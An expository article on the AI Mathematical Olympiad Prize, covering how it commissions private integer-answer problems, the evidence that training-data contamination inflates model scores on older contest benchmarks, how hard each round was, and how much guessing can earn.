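# How the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize writes new problems and guards against training-data contamination

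## The AIMO Prize and the problem of contaminated test questions

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) is a $10 million fund for openly shared AI models that can solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched it in November 2023. The prize judges models by the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which countries enter teams of six school students. Each student works alone on six very hard problems over two days. An expert panel marks the written solutions and awards gold, silver and bronze medals.

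In *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, XTX Markets promised a $5 million grand prize to the first publicly shared model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at the standard of an IMO gold medal. Up to $5 million more goes to progress prizes for reaching milestones toward that goal.

AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* lists three founding design principles:

- Models must take in the problems in the same format as human contestants, and must write solutions that people can read and an expert panel can grade by the usual olympiad criteria.
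- The grand prize goes to a performance equivalent to an IMO gold medal, in a competition that AIMO has approved.
- Nobody collects a prize without having followed AIMO's public sharing protocol by the time of the award.

These describe the prize's eventual goal better than its early competitions. The three progress prize competitions so far, AIMO1 (2024), AIMO2 (2024 to 2025) and AIMO3 (2025 to 2026), ran on Kaggle, where software checked only the final number and no panel read the reasoning. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a further competition in which experts grade proofs for six IMO-style problems. It is open only to models built on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families.

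Closed models had reached the gold-medal standard by then. In July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved gold on that year's IMO problems, within the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Neither result came from an AIMO competition, and AIMO's prize money is for models that others can download and rerun.

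### How a Kaggle code competition works

Kaggle hosts data-science contests. In a code competition, entrants never receive the test. They upload a program, in this case a language model plus the code that prompts it and picks out its answers. Kaggle runs the program on its own machines to solve the hidden problems and returns a score. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, two members of the team that won AIMO2 submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for its score on 50 problems. Colleagues in Europe and Armenia then spent their day modifying the model.

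The program runs without an internet connection, so it must include everything it needs. ARC Prize, which runs another contest on Kaggle, notes that its own entrants therefore cannot use models such as GPT or Claude, which are available only over the internet. The lack of a connection also prevents a program from sending out the hidden problems.

AIMO1 ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024, with problems below IMO difficulty and a prize pool of $1.048 million. Under the terms in AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, the top five teams would share $253,952 if they met minimum criteria. The rest was for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public leaderboard, which entrants see during the contest, and the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes. Winners had to publish their code, method, data and model parameters. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues report in *AIMO Interpretability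 Challenge* (2026) that by AIMO3 the competition was drawing more than 4,000 teams.

Old olympiad problems are a poor test of AI models because of contamination, meaning that the problems may have been in the models' training data. Using them would otherwise be far cheaper than writing new ones.

### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test problems, their answers or close variants in the material that developers use to train or select a model. It matters because a correct answer is evidence of reasoning only if a model that cannot reason would probably have got the problem wrong. Suppose a model that can reason solves a certain problem 80% of the time, and a model that cannot reason gets it right by luck 4% of the time. A correct answer is then 20 times as likely to come from the first model as from the second, if each attempts the problem equally often.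 But if both models were trained on the problem and its answer, the second may also be right 80% of the time, and a correct answer would no longer be evidence of reasoning.

Exact copies of test questions are the simplest form of contamination, and they get into training data even when developers are looking out for them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

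Paraphrases and near-duplicates are harder to catch. Developers usually clean their training data by searching for text that also occurs in the test. The GPT-3 filter searches for shared sequences of 13 words, and the GPT-4 filter searches for 50 matching characters. These filters miss a problem whose names and wording have been changed, even though its solution is the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate when learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They collected such duplicates for problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and ran the standard filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed about 11%.

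To measure how much the duplicates help, they also trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half left out of training. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score. When the researchers reduced the duplicates to the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, scores on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points.

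Spiesberger and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the benchmark rather than the underlying skill, since its score on a related test of detective stories stayed flat. That test is a weak control, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it and its score might have stayed flat even if the skill had improved. Their experiments also cover code and logic puzzles, so the 20 points should not be applied to olympiad mathematics. But if the effect is fairly general, deleting the leaked problems from a test would not correct the score, because the leak would have raised performance on the remaining problems too.

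A score can also be inflated when no test problem appears in the training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, count it as contamination when developers use a test to tune a model's settings or to choose between models. Suppose 20 equally good versions of a model each have an even chance of solving each of 50 problems. Each version would average 25 correct answers, give or take three or four. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score 31 or 32, so a team that picks that version and reports its score overstates its ability by six or seven problems. Real versions of one model share most of their strengths and mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. Hiding the problems does not prevent this inflation, since the team needs only the scores to pick a version.

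### Why old contest problems leak

Past olympiad papers are poor material for a clean test because people post them online within hours of the contest and then post solutions, often several for each problem. The Art of Problem Solving forum has been accumulating such threads for years. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that turns the forum into training data, built because olympiad problems with good solutions are scarce and expensive to produce by other means. Test-makers also draw on the forum because of this scarcity.

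Ready-made collections spread the problems further. *02 Data Understanding*, an entrant's notes on AIMO1, lists several of these collections as possible outside data, including MATH and OlympiadBench, which other researchers use as tests. Public code repositories also contain copies of benchmark problems with their official solutions. Developers routinely collect these repositories when they gather text from the web, so they can contaminate a model without having heard of the benchmark.

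### How much contamination researchers have found

The best-known measurement of contamination in contest mathematics uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers. AIME 2024 had become a standard test for language models. Balunovic and colleagues run MathArena, which tests models on new contests as soon as the organisers release the problems. They compared each model's score on AIME 2024 with its score on AIME 2025.

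Comparing a model's 2024 and 2025 scores directly would mislead, because one year's test may be easier. The researchers therefore used human contestants' scores to set an expected score for each model. If a model's 2025 score matched the 90th percentile of students that year, its expected 2024 score was the 90th percentile score from 2024. Most models beat that expectation on AIME 2024 by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by nearly 60%. The same comparison on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) gave a much smaller discrepancy. The researchers think this is probably because HMMT is less prominent and appears less often in training data.

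The typical margin is suggestive but not conclusive, since 10% of an AIME year is only three problems. All the models faced the same 30 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If a few 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than teenagers, all the models' scores would rise, and comparing them with human scores would not correct for that. The HMMT result reduces this concern somewhat. The outlier is stronger evidence, since its 60% margin is around 18 problems, and it is hard to think of a quirk of difficulty that would give one model 18 extra problems and the others only three to six.

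Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorized a problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the opening of a problem and let them continue the text. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2 to the power 24 a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the wording, which stops before any mention of powers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, made up a different question, about divisors.

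The researchers repeated this across several benchmarks. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Given the same 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. Skill at mathematics does not explain this, because the missing text usually contains the question. The fall to zero on the two newest sets is what one would expect if only the older problems were in the training data. The completion rate also depends on how much of the text the model is given. With 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed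 10%, presumably because AIME problems tend to end in stock phrases that a model can guess.

Several groups had trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers, and found that MATH-500 scores rose even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues set out to explain why. They reproduced the result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but saw little or no benefit with Llama. They then switched to randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers it already remembered. This evidence is less decisive than the completion test, because long calculations differ from contest problems in more ways than novelty, and the researchers also had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. Still, if they are right,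 contamination had misled people about how training works as well as about which model was best.

Contamination can also affect marks on written proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares models' marks on olympiad problems from before and after each model's training-data cutoff. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 1.01 points more on the older problems, a difference of 14.4%, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.44 more and DeepSeek-R1 0.40 more. All three models did better on the older problems from the IMO, but the pattern was mixed or reversed on the European Girls' and Asian Pacific olympiads, so differences in difficulty between years probably explain some of the gap.

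Suspicion of contamination predates these studies. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of the grade-school benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, although the scores of the leading models at the time barely dropped. The old tests are still in use. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2026 paper on training methods, includes AIME 2024 scores with a caution about contamination, alongside scores on a newer HMMT set.

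### Practising on past papers

Human contestants also train on past papers, some on hundreds, and nobody treats their results as contaminated, so it can seem unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard.

AIMO holds models to the same rule as students, who may practise on anything that was public before the test but may not see the test itself. The AIMO Prize's *Updates* page points entrants to past questions from the American Mathematics Competitions and the AIME as resources. A student who saw the paper the night before would be disqualified, however well they understood the solutions. AIME 2024 was a fair test when students sat it and is good practice material now, but it cannot fairly test a model that has already practised on it.

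A model can train on nearly all the olympiad problems in print, far more than even a devoted student gets through, and some of them will resemble whatever the setters write next. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. Eight of the 30 AIME problems were already online in a similar form, which is a lot for a contest whose organisers vet their problems for originality. The search found only one such problem from HMMT. The matches were mostly easier problems, and the researchers do not think they changed the overall results.

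Whether a model that trained on one of those eight had practised or had seen the test depends partly on the definition of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues would count as a duplicate either a close match or a more general problem that includes the test problem as a special case. By the latter standard, much ordinary teaching is contamination. It seems more useful to fault the question, because if a well-read candidate, human or model, can answer it from memory, it measures what the candidate has read.

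MathArena guards against contamination by testing models on each contest within hours, or at most a few days, of its release. It gives three reasons for preferring this to a secret test: outsiders cannot verify results on problems they are not allowed to see, the owners may give some companies access and not others, and good secret problems are expensive (Humanity's Last Exam, a private set of hard questions in dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions). *RIMO* (2025), which presents another olympiad benchmark, similarly argues that AIMO's competitive format limits how far later researchers can reproduce a comparison.

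These drawbacks are real, but AIMO could hardly adopt the MathArena method. AIMO1 stayed open for almost three months, and entrants in such a competition keep retraining and resubmitting until the last day. If the problems were public, they would be in somebody's training data by the second week. AIMO therefore needs unpublished problems, and the eight AIME problems suggest that its setters also have to check how closely each new problem resembles the thousands already online.

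## Writing new problems and setting their difficulty

AIMO commissions new problems and keeps them private. A test-maker could instead reuse problems from past contests or wait for a contest that takes place after a model's release.

| | Past contests | Contests after a model's release | New private problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Low, since the contest's organisers write the problems | High |
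| Freshness | Poor | Good for a few days | Good while the problems stay secret |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can rerun the test | Anyone can rerun it, but newer models may have trained on it | Outsiders need the owner's help |
| Equal access | Everyone has the problems | Everyone gets the problems at the same time | Depends on the owner |

Problems from past contests are cheaper than new ones, and many students and coaches have already worked through them. Someone would probably have found any mistake in an official answer, and the students' marks show how hard each problem was. New private problems lack both this wide checking and a record of students' marks.

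Some test-makers try to keep this advantage by rewording old problems. The basic set of the proof benchmark in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) consists mostly of rephrased problems. The advanced set has 30 problems: 18 new ones by IMO medallists, six altered versions of IMO 2024 problems, and six unaltered problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Rewording takes little work but protects poorly against contamination, because training on one version of a problem can raise a model's score on another, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with logic puzzles.

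Changing the numbers goes a little further. Štefánik and colleagues took an AIMO2 reference problem about a triangle with sides 108, 126 and 39, replaced the lengths with variables, and wrote a short program that computes the answer for other lengths. They report that such variants can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2, which suggests that some correct answers depend on details that should not matter. But new numbers can also make a problem harder. In the original triangle, one angle is twice another, which makes one side tangent to the circle in the problem and simplifies the solution. This shortcut isn't available for most other lengths.

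Keeping problems private means trusting their owner to be fair. MathArena worries about unequal access, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps mostly private, is a real example. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. AIMO has less of a conflict of interest, since its funder is a trading firm and every entrant's program is tested on the same hidden problems on Kaggle's machines. Outsiders still cannot rerun the test themselves, but AIMO can reuse problems it hasn't published. Its organisers are supplying 30 of them as the hidden test for the competition that Štefánik and colleagues are running on whether models reason robustly.

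### What AIMO commissions

Each round needs 110 problems. AIMO publishes ten of them with answers, as reference problems that show entrants the style and difficulty, and keeps 50 hidden for each of the two leaderboards. According to the AIMO1 entrant's notes in *Data Understanding*, every problem is plain text with formulas in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, and AIMO supplies a handout on notation. The reference problems are at most about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

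No problem uses a diagram, even in geometry. This lets models that cannot read images compete, but setters have to leave out any figure that is too awkward to describe in words. Fixed notation also makes the problems fairer. For instance, mathematicians disagree on whether the natural numbers include 0, which can change the answer to a counting problem by one.

AIMO has not disclosed who writes the problems, although AIMO Prize names the ten members of the advisory committee, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao. AIMO also has not published how many people check each answer, how it looks for earlier versions of a problem, or how many drafts it rejects. Naming the setters might expose them to pressure from entrants, but AIMO could describe its checks without revealing any problems.

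Other test-makers have described theirs. An, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AMO-Bench*, set out how they produced 50 new problems of IMO difficulty or above:

- An expert with olympiad experience writes the problem and a full step-by-step solution.
- At least three experts review it blind. They check that the wording is clear, the solution is correct and the mathematics is within the olympiad syllabus, and they say whether they have met a very similar problem.
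- The researchers compare the text with existing datasets, looking for shared runs of ten words, and search the web for similar problems.
- An expert confirms that the problem is at least as hard as an IMO problem, and at least two advanced AI models must fail on it. A model fails if it gets any of three attempts wrong.

Word matching misses reworded problems, so the process relies on the reviewers' memories and the web search to catch them. Neither is foolproof. For example, eight of the 2025 AIME problems had earlier versions online.

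### How hard each round was

| Competition | Intended difficulty | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| AIMO1 (2024) | Below olympiad level | 29/50 |
| AIMO2 (2024 to 2025) | National olympiad | 34/50 |
| AIMO3 (2025 to 2026) | Up to the IMO | 46/50 |

AIhub compares the AIMO1 problems to those on the AIME and the AMC 12, an exam that American students take to qualify for the AIME. The AIMO2 score is from NVIDIA, whose team won. The other two scores are from the *AIMO* page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The page is a weak source for the 46, but the score is consistent with *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, a talk on AIMO3 by an entrant, Nakago (2026), who says that nobody reached 47.

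The difficulty labels are approximate. National olympiads mark written proofs, while AIMO checks only a numerical answer, so a student who earns half the marks on the US olympiad would not necessarily solve half of the AIMO2 problems.

A problem separates two programs only if one solves it and the other does not. If every program solved the same 45 of the 50 problems and no others, the organisers could not tell which was best. The 2025 IMO came close to this for AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that models already on the market could sometimes solve its medium-difficulty problems and that the experimental models did not solve the hardest one, so there were few problems on which the experimental models could show progress.

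A spread of difficulty suits AIMO because it has to write its problems months before it knows what level the programs will reach. In AIMO2 the best score on the public leaderboard rose from 7 on 20 October 2024 to 27 by late January, so problems that separated October's programs from one another would have separated January's poorly. The drawback of a spread is that it leaves fewer problems near any one level, and programs near a given level are best separated by problems of that difficulty. The winner of AIMO3 missed only four problems, which left little room for a slightly better program to score higher.

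Problem setters usually estimate difficulty by considering how students would do. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) rates olympiad problems in steps of five up to 50, with a typical second or fifth IMO problem at 25. Human difficulty is still a fair guide to what some AI systems find hard. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that official graders gave 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold cutoff. It solved four of the six problems completely and earned one point each on the third and sixth, which are traditionally the hardest. Other AI systems had earned full marks on the 2026 problems by July, so IMO difficulty is no longer enough to make a problem too hard for the strongest models.

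### Why AIMO made each round harder

The rapid improvement of open models was a better reason to make AIMO2 harder than the AIMO1 scores were, since the AIMO1 winner solved only 29 problems. Members of a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the AIMO2 scores in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, a thread started by Rute (2024). The top score stayed at 10 for weeks, then rose to 18 on 29 November 2024 and to 20 a day later, after the release of the open model QwQ-32B-Preview. It rose from 25 to 27 in January, when the organisers allowed DeepSeek-R1. Neither model came from an AIMO entrant. If the problems had been as easy as AIMO1's, releases like these might have brought many teams close to full marks at once.

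Exams at the AIMO1 level soon became too easy. By October 2025, An and colleagues had reported that some models scored above 90% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams.

AIMO3 launched with a promise of "significantly increased problem difficulty", according to eFinancialCareers. Even so, the top public score had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). Winning scores have risen in every round even though the problems got harder, so the programs must have improved faster than the difficulty rose. The scores don't measure how much the programs improved, because each round used new problems, but AIMO could find out by running an old winner on a newer set.

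### Problems that a computer cannot simply search

The AIMO2 announcement, which Rute quotes, said its problems would be "AI hard", meaning they would need mathematical reasoning, not brute-force calculation or guesswork. A problem can be hard for a student but easy for a program that tries every case. Most winning AIMO1 entries used a language model to write Python programs that calculated or searched for the answer.

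Some AIMO1 problems were well suited to brute-force search by a program. One reference problem asks for the sum of the only increasing geometric sequence of five two-digit whole numbers. The first two terms determine the other three, so there are only 4,005 pairs to try. A short program immediately finds 16, 24, 36, 54, 81, which sum to 211.

Not all of AIMO2's reference problems met the new requirement. In one, three airlines fly from an island, one every 100 days, one every 120 days and one every 150 days. The task is to find the longest run of days without a flight that must occur, whatever days the airlines start on. The answer is 79. A student has to prove that every timetable has a gap of at least 79 days and find a timetable with no gap longer than that.

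Alex Meiburg objected in the same thread that a computer can try every case:

1. Fix the timetable of the airline that flies every 150 days.
2. The 100-day airline can then start on any of 100 days and the 120-day airline on any of 120, which gives 12,000 combinations.
3. Each combination repeats after 600 days, the smallest number that 100, 120 and 150 all divide. The program goes through those days, continuing into the next cycle if a gap runs past the end, and records the longest gap.
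4. The smallest of the 12,000 recorded gaps is the answer.

Terence Tao estimated that the computation would take 100 × 120 × 600, or about 7 million, steps and agreed that it was feasible. An ordinary laptop can do it in seconds, and the program works without the idea behind the proof.

Meiburg had also objected to a problem about a three-digit number n. If someone writes any other three-digit number 10^2024 times in a row, or 10^2024 + 2 times, the result must be divisible by n. Meiburg suggested trying every n, then withdrew the objection when Tao pointed out that the numbers involved have about 10^2024 digits, far too many to write down. The objection was stronger than Meiburg realised, because a program can find the remainder of such a number without writing it out, using roughly 7,000 squarings per number. With only 900 candidates for n, the search is easy for anyone who knows repeated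 squaring, a standard programming technique.

Meiburg judged the other eight problems "calculator resistant" because they need some mathematical insight before a program can help. One of them defines S(n) as the sum of the digits of n and asks for S(S(1) + S(2) + ... + S(N)), where N is 10^100 − 2. A program that added the terms one by one would never finish. The solver can instead consider all the numbers from 0 to 10^100 − 1 together, padding the short ones with zeros to 100 digits. Each digit then averages 4.5, so the average digit sum is 450 and the total is 450 × 10^100. The sum in the problem ends at 10^100 − 2, so the solver subtracts 900, the digit sum of 10^100 − 1. The result starts with 44, continues with 98 nines and ends in 100, so its digits add up to 8 + 882 + 1 = 891.

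Even the answer to this problem can be guessed. If N is 8, 98, 998 or 9,998, the sum inside the outer S is 36, 882, 13,473 or 179,964. A program can compute these instantly, and a model that spots the formula behind them can reach 891 without proving anything. The obvious search doesn't solve the problem, but calling it "AI hard" seems too strong. A practical check would be to give a good programmer an hour with each draft problem and reject those that a search can solve. AIMO has not said whether it does anything like this.

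### New problems with familiar ideas

A problem can have new wording and numbers and still need only an idea that models have been trained on many times. Another AIMO2 reference problem is nearly an example of this. Alice writes the whole numbers from 1 to n on a board, Bob erases ten of them, and the mean of the rest is 3000/37. The task is to find the remainder when n times the sum of the erased numbers is divided by 997.

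An old American contest problem has the same set-up, with one erased number and a mean of 35 7/17. Both problems start with the same two steps. First, erasing a few numbers can change the mean only slightly, which in Bob's problem puts n between 152 and 171. Second, the remaining numbers have a whole-number sum, so their count, n − 10, must be a multiple of 37. Only n = 158 fits. The numbers from 1 to 158 add up to 12,561 and the remaining 148 add up to 12,000, so the erased numbers add up to 561 and the remainder is 902. A student who had solved the old problem would know how to start this one, even though no search for matching text would connect the two.

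Problems in answer-only contests are often difficult because they require careful calculation. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the hard part is calculating correctly in about 12 minutes. *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* similarly finds that the problems need one or two fairly standard ideas and a lot of care, although the ideas in the hardest problems are less easy to spot.

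Rejecting every problem built on a familiar idea would be too strict, because the olympiad syllabus is narrow and applying a known method to a new case is a real skill. Familiar ideas are reasonable in the easier part of a set, where AIMO needs problems that weaker programs can solve. They do more harm among the hardest problems, where a program can get credit for originality when it only needed a well-known solution. For each hard problem, reviewers could look for the closest known problem and check whether its solution also works for the new one.

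### Wrong answers in a hidden set

New problems can also have wrong official answers, which somebody usually notices when the test is public. In AIMO1, entrants worked through the ten reference problems by hand on the competition's forum. *Data Understanding* assumes that the 100 hidden problems were correct too, since entrants see only a total score and can do little to check them.

FrontierMath had many errors even though experts wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human checks, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Earlier human reviews had flagged only about one problem in 20, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. If that is right, the earlier reviewers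 missed most of the errors.

The rate for olympiad problems should be much lower, because an experienced olympiad coach can check an AIMO problem in an afternoon. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days, so few people can check one properly.

Choosing problems because AI models fail on them raises the share with wrong official answers, since a model that solves such a problem correctly is marked wrong. Suppose five of 100 drafts have wrong answers, and the models solve 60 of the other 95. A setter who keeps only the problems the models failed is left with 35 sound problems and all five faulty ones, so the share of errors rises from 5% to 12.5%. AMO-Bench filters problems this way, which makes its three blind reviews more important.

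Errors in the answer key may do little harm to a ranking, because every good program loses the same points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting FrontierMath raised every model's score and left their order much the same. Errors matter more for a prize with a fixed threshold. AIMO3 offered about $1.59 million for a score of 47 out of 50. If four answers in the key had been wrong, a perfect program would have scored 46 and missed the prize.

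The winner's score of 46 is not much reason to suspect the official answers. Nakago says that an open model could reach 47 if the best of 20 attempts at each problem counted. If that figure is for the hidden problems, a model found at least 47 of the official answers, and it is unlikely to have matched many wrong ones by chance. AIMO could settle the question by listing the problems where the best programs agree with one another but not with the official answer, then having someone solve those again.

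## Choosing integer answers and limiting what a guess can earn

In all three progress prize competitions, the answer to every problem was a single whole number, zero or above. Software can compare two whole numbers exactly and with almost no computation, and an entrant has no grounds to dispute the mark unless the official answer is wrong.

Most other answer formats need a judge. A formula can be written correctly in many ways, so test-makers who accept formulas often ask a language model whether an answer matches the official one. *RIMO* gives an example from the benchmark Omni-MATH. The official answer was a single formula for all n, while the model under test gave one formula for even n and another for odd n. GPT-4o, acting as judge, worked out that the two answers were equivalent but still marked the model wrong for writing its answer differently.

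Proofs take far more work to mark than integer answers. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, needed thirty experts for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, or more than one expert-day per solution. Olympiad proofs are quicker to read but still need careful marking. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team had to make major revisions to most of its draft marking schemes for the 2026 US olympiad, and it reviewed every solution by hand after its automated judges had finished.

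If each of AIMO3's 4,000 teams submits one entry, the entries produce 200,000 answers to 50 problems. If those answers were proofs that took ten minutes each to mark, one person would need almost 17 years of full-time work. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 human-graded proofs and describes such a dataset as expensive to create, while 100 AIMO entries produce about that many answers in a single run.

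### Turning a problem into one integer

Many good problems have answers that aren't whole numbers. In AIMO2's triangle problem, for example, BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39. The bisector of angle B meets AC at X. Y is the other point on the circle through A, B and X that is as far from C as X is. The line XY meets BC at E, and the solver has to find the length BE.

1. The angle bisector theorem gives CX = 126 × 108/(108 + 39) = 648/7.
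2. CX × CA is then 11,664, which is exactly 108², so BC touches the circle at B.
3. Draw a second circle with centre C through X and Y. From any point of line XY outside the two circles, the tangents to them are equally long. For E, this means BE² = CE² − CX².
4. Since CE = 108 − BE, the equation gives BE = (108² − CX²)/216 = 702/49.

The problem therefore defines m/n as BE in lowest terms and asks for m + n, which is 751. Asking for a decimal would have required a rule about rounding. The drawback is an extra step that a program can get wrong after doing all the geometry. If it doesn't simplify 1404/98, it gets the wrong sum.

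The setter also has to choose the lengths carefully. With BC = 109, CA = 126 and AB = 40, the denominator of BE would be 4,785,433.

When an answer is too large, AIMO asks for the remainder after dividing it by a fixed number, the modulus. According to *Data Understanding*, AIMO1 applied a modulus of 1,000 to every problem, so entrants gave the last three digits. AIMO2 kept the range of 0 to 999. AIMO3 widened it to 0 to 99,999, and its reference problems include the modulus in the question when one is needed.

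In one AIMO2 reference problem, Fred and George enter a tennis tournament with 4,046 other players, and the task is to count the ways to pair everyone in the first round so that the two don't meet. Fred has 4,046 possible opponents, and the remaining players can pair up in 4045 × 4043 × ... × 3 × 1 ways. Multiplying these gives a number with more than 6,000 digits, the last three of which are 250.

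However, a modulus of 1,000 can reveal part of the answer. In the tennis problem, 4,046 is twice an odd number, and the long product is an odd multiple of 125. The count is therefore an odd multiple of 250, so its last three digits can only be 250 or 750. A program that gets this far can guess between the two and be right half the time. Two of AIMO3's ten reference problems use a modulus of 99,991, the largest prime below 100,000, which removes this shortcut.

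Converting an existing proof problem to have a numerical answer is riskier than writing a problem with such an answer from the start. *RIMO* rewrites 335 IMO problems to have whole-number answers and claims that they remain as difficult. One example uses an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is ij/(n + 1), rounded down. The original problem was to find every n for which the entries add up to n²(n − 1)/4. The answer is every n for which n + 1 is prime, and the hard part is proving this.

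*RIMO* instead requires the smallest such n that is not prime. A program can find it by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, without a proof. The official answer, 4, is also wrong. It should be 1, because 1 is not prime and, when n is 1, the table holds a single 0 and the formula gives 0.

### What a guess is worth

On a 50-question test with five options per question, random guessing earns ten points on average. With integer answers, a single entrant gains almost nothing by guessing, but correct guesses add up across many entrants. The table assumes that guesses are independent and that every allowed number is equally likely.

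| | 1,000 possible answers (AIMO1, AIMO2) | 100,000 possible answers (AIMO3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of one guesser on 50 problems | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Chance that at least one of 2,000 guessers gets a given problem | 86% | 2% |
| Expected number of problems that at least one of them gets | 43 | 1 |

The chance in the middle row is 1 minus the chance that all 2,000 guesses miss. With 1,000 possible answers, each guess misses with probability 0.999, and 0.999 to the power of 2,000 is about 0.135.

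Guessing can inflate a figure that AIMO calls AIMO2-combined, which counts a problem as solved if any team in AIMO2 solved it. The figure is 47 out of 50, compared with a winning score of 34, but it may overstate what open models could jointly do. If 2,000 entries guessed every answer at random, their combined score would be 47 or more about 8% of the time. If the teams could solve only 30 of the problems and guessed on the other 20, their expected combined score would still be about 47. With AIMO3's answer range, it would be just over 30.

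Real guesses are not random, which can raise or lower the odds of a correct one. Many AIMO2 teams ran the same few open models, which tend to make the same mistakes. If 2,000 entries produced only 200 different guesses at a problem, the chance that at least one was correct would fall from 86% to 20%. But a model that has half-solved a problem guesses among plausible values, so its chance of being correct is much better than one in a thousand.

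AIMO could show how much luck contributed by publishing the number of teams that solved each problem. If 2,000 entries guessed at random, about two would get each problem right, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain 50 teams solving a problem, but it could easily explain one team doing so.

The wider range in AIMO3 also protects less than the table suggests, because setters don't spread their answers evenly over it. Five of the ten reference problems have answers below 1,000. If the hidden problems are similar, an entrant who guesses only numbers below 1,000 should expect 0.025 points, 50 times as many as the table gives. That is still very little for one entrant, but 2,000 such entrants would between them guess about 43% of the problems correctly, not 2%. Wording can help a little by hiding the size of an answer. One AIMO3 problem asks for a remainder after division by 100,000, although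 the answer is only 520.

AIMO takes no points off for wrong answers, so a program that can't solve a problem should always guess. First Proof introduced negative marks in October 2026 to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than answer it wrongly. In AIMO, even a tiny penalty would make random guesses lose points on average. The penalty would have to be more than a quarter of a point to deter a program from submitting an answer it estimates has a 20% chance of being right.

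### Finding the right answer and recognising it

A combined score counts an answer as found even if nobody could have picked it out from the wrong ones. The difference between finding the right answer and choosing it also matters for a single program, which usually attempts each problem many times but can submit only one answer. Nakago's figure of 47 for an open model counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Nakago contrasts this measure with majority voting, in which the program submits its most frequent answer. No team reached 47 by majority voting or any other method of choosing an answer.

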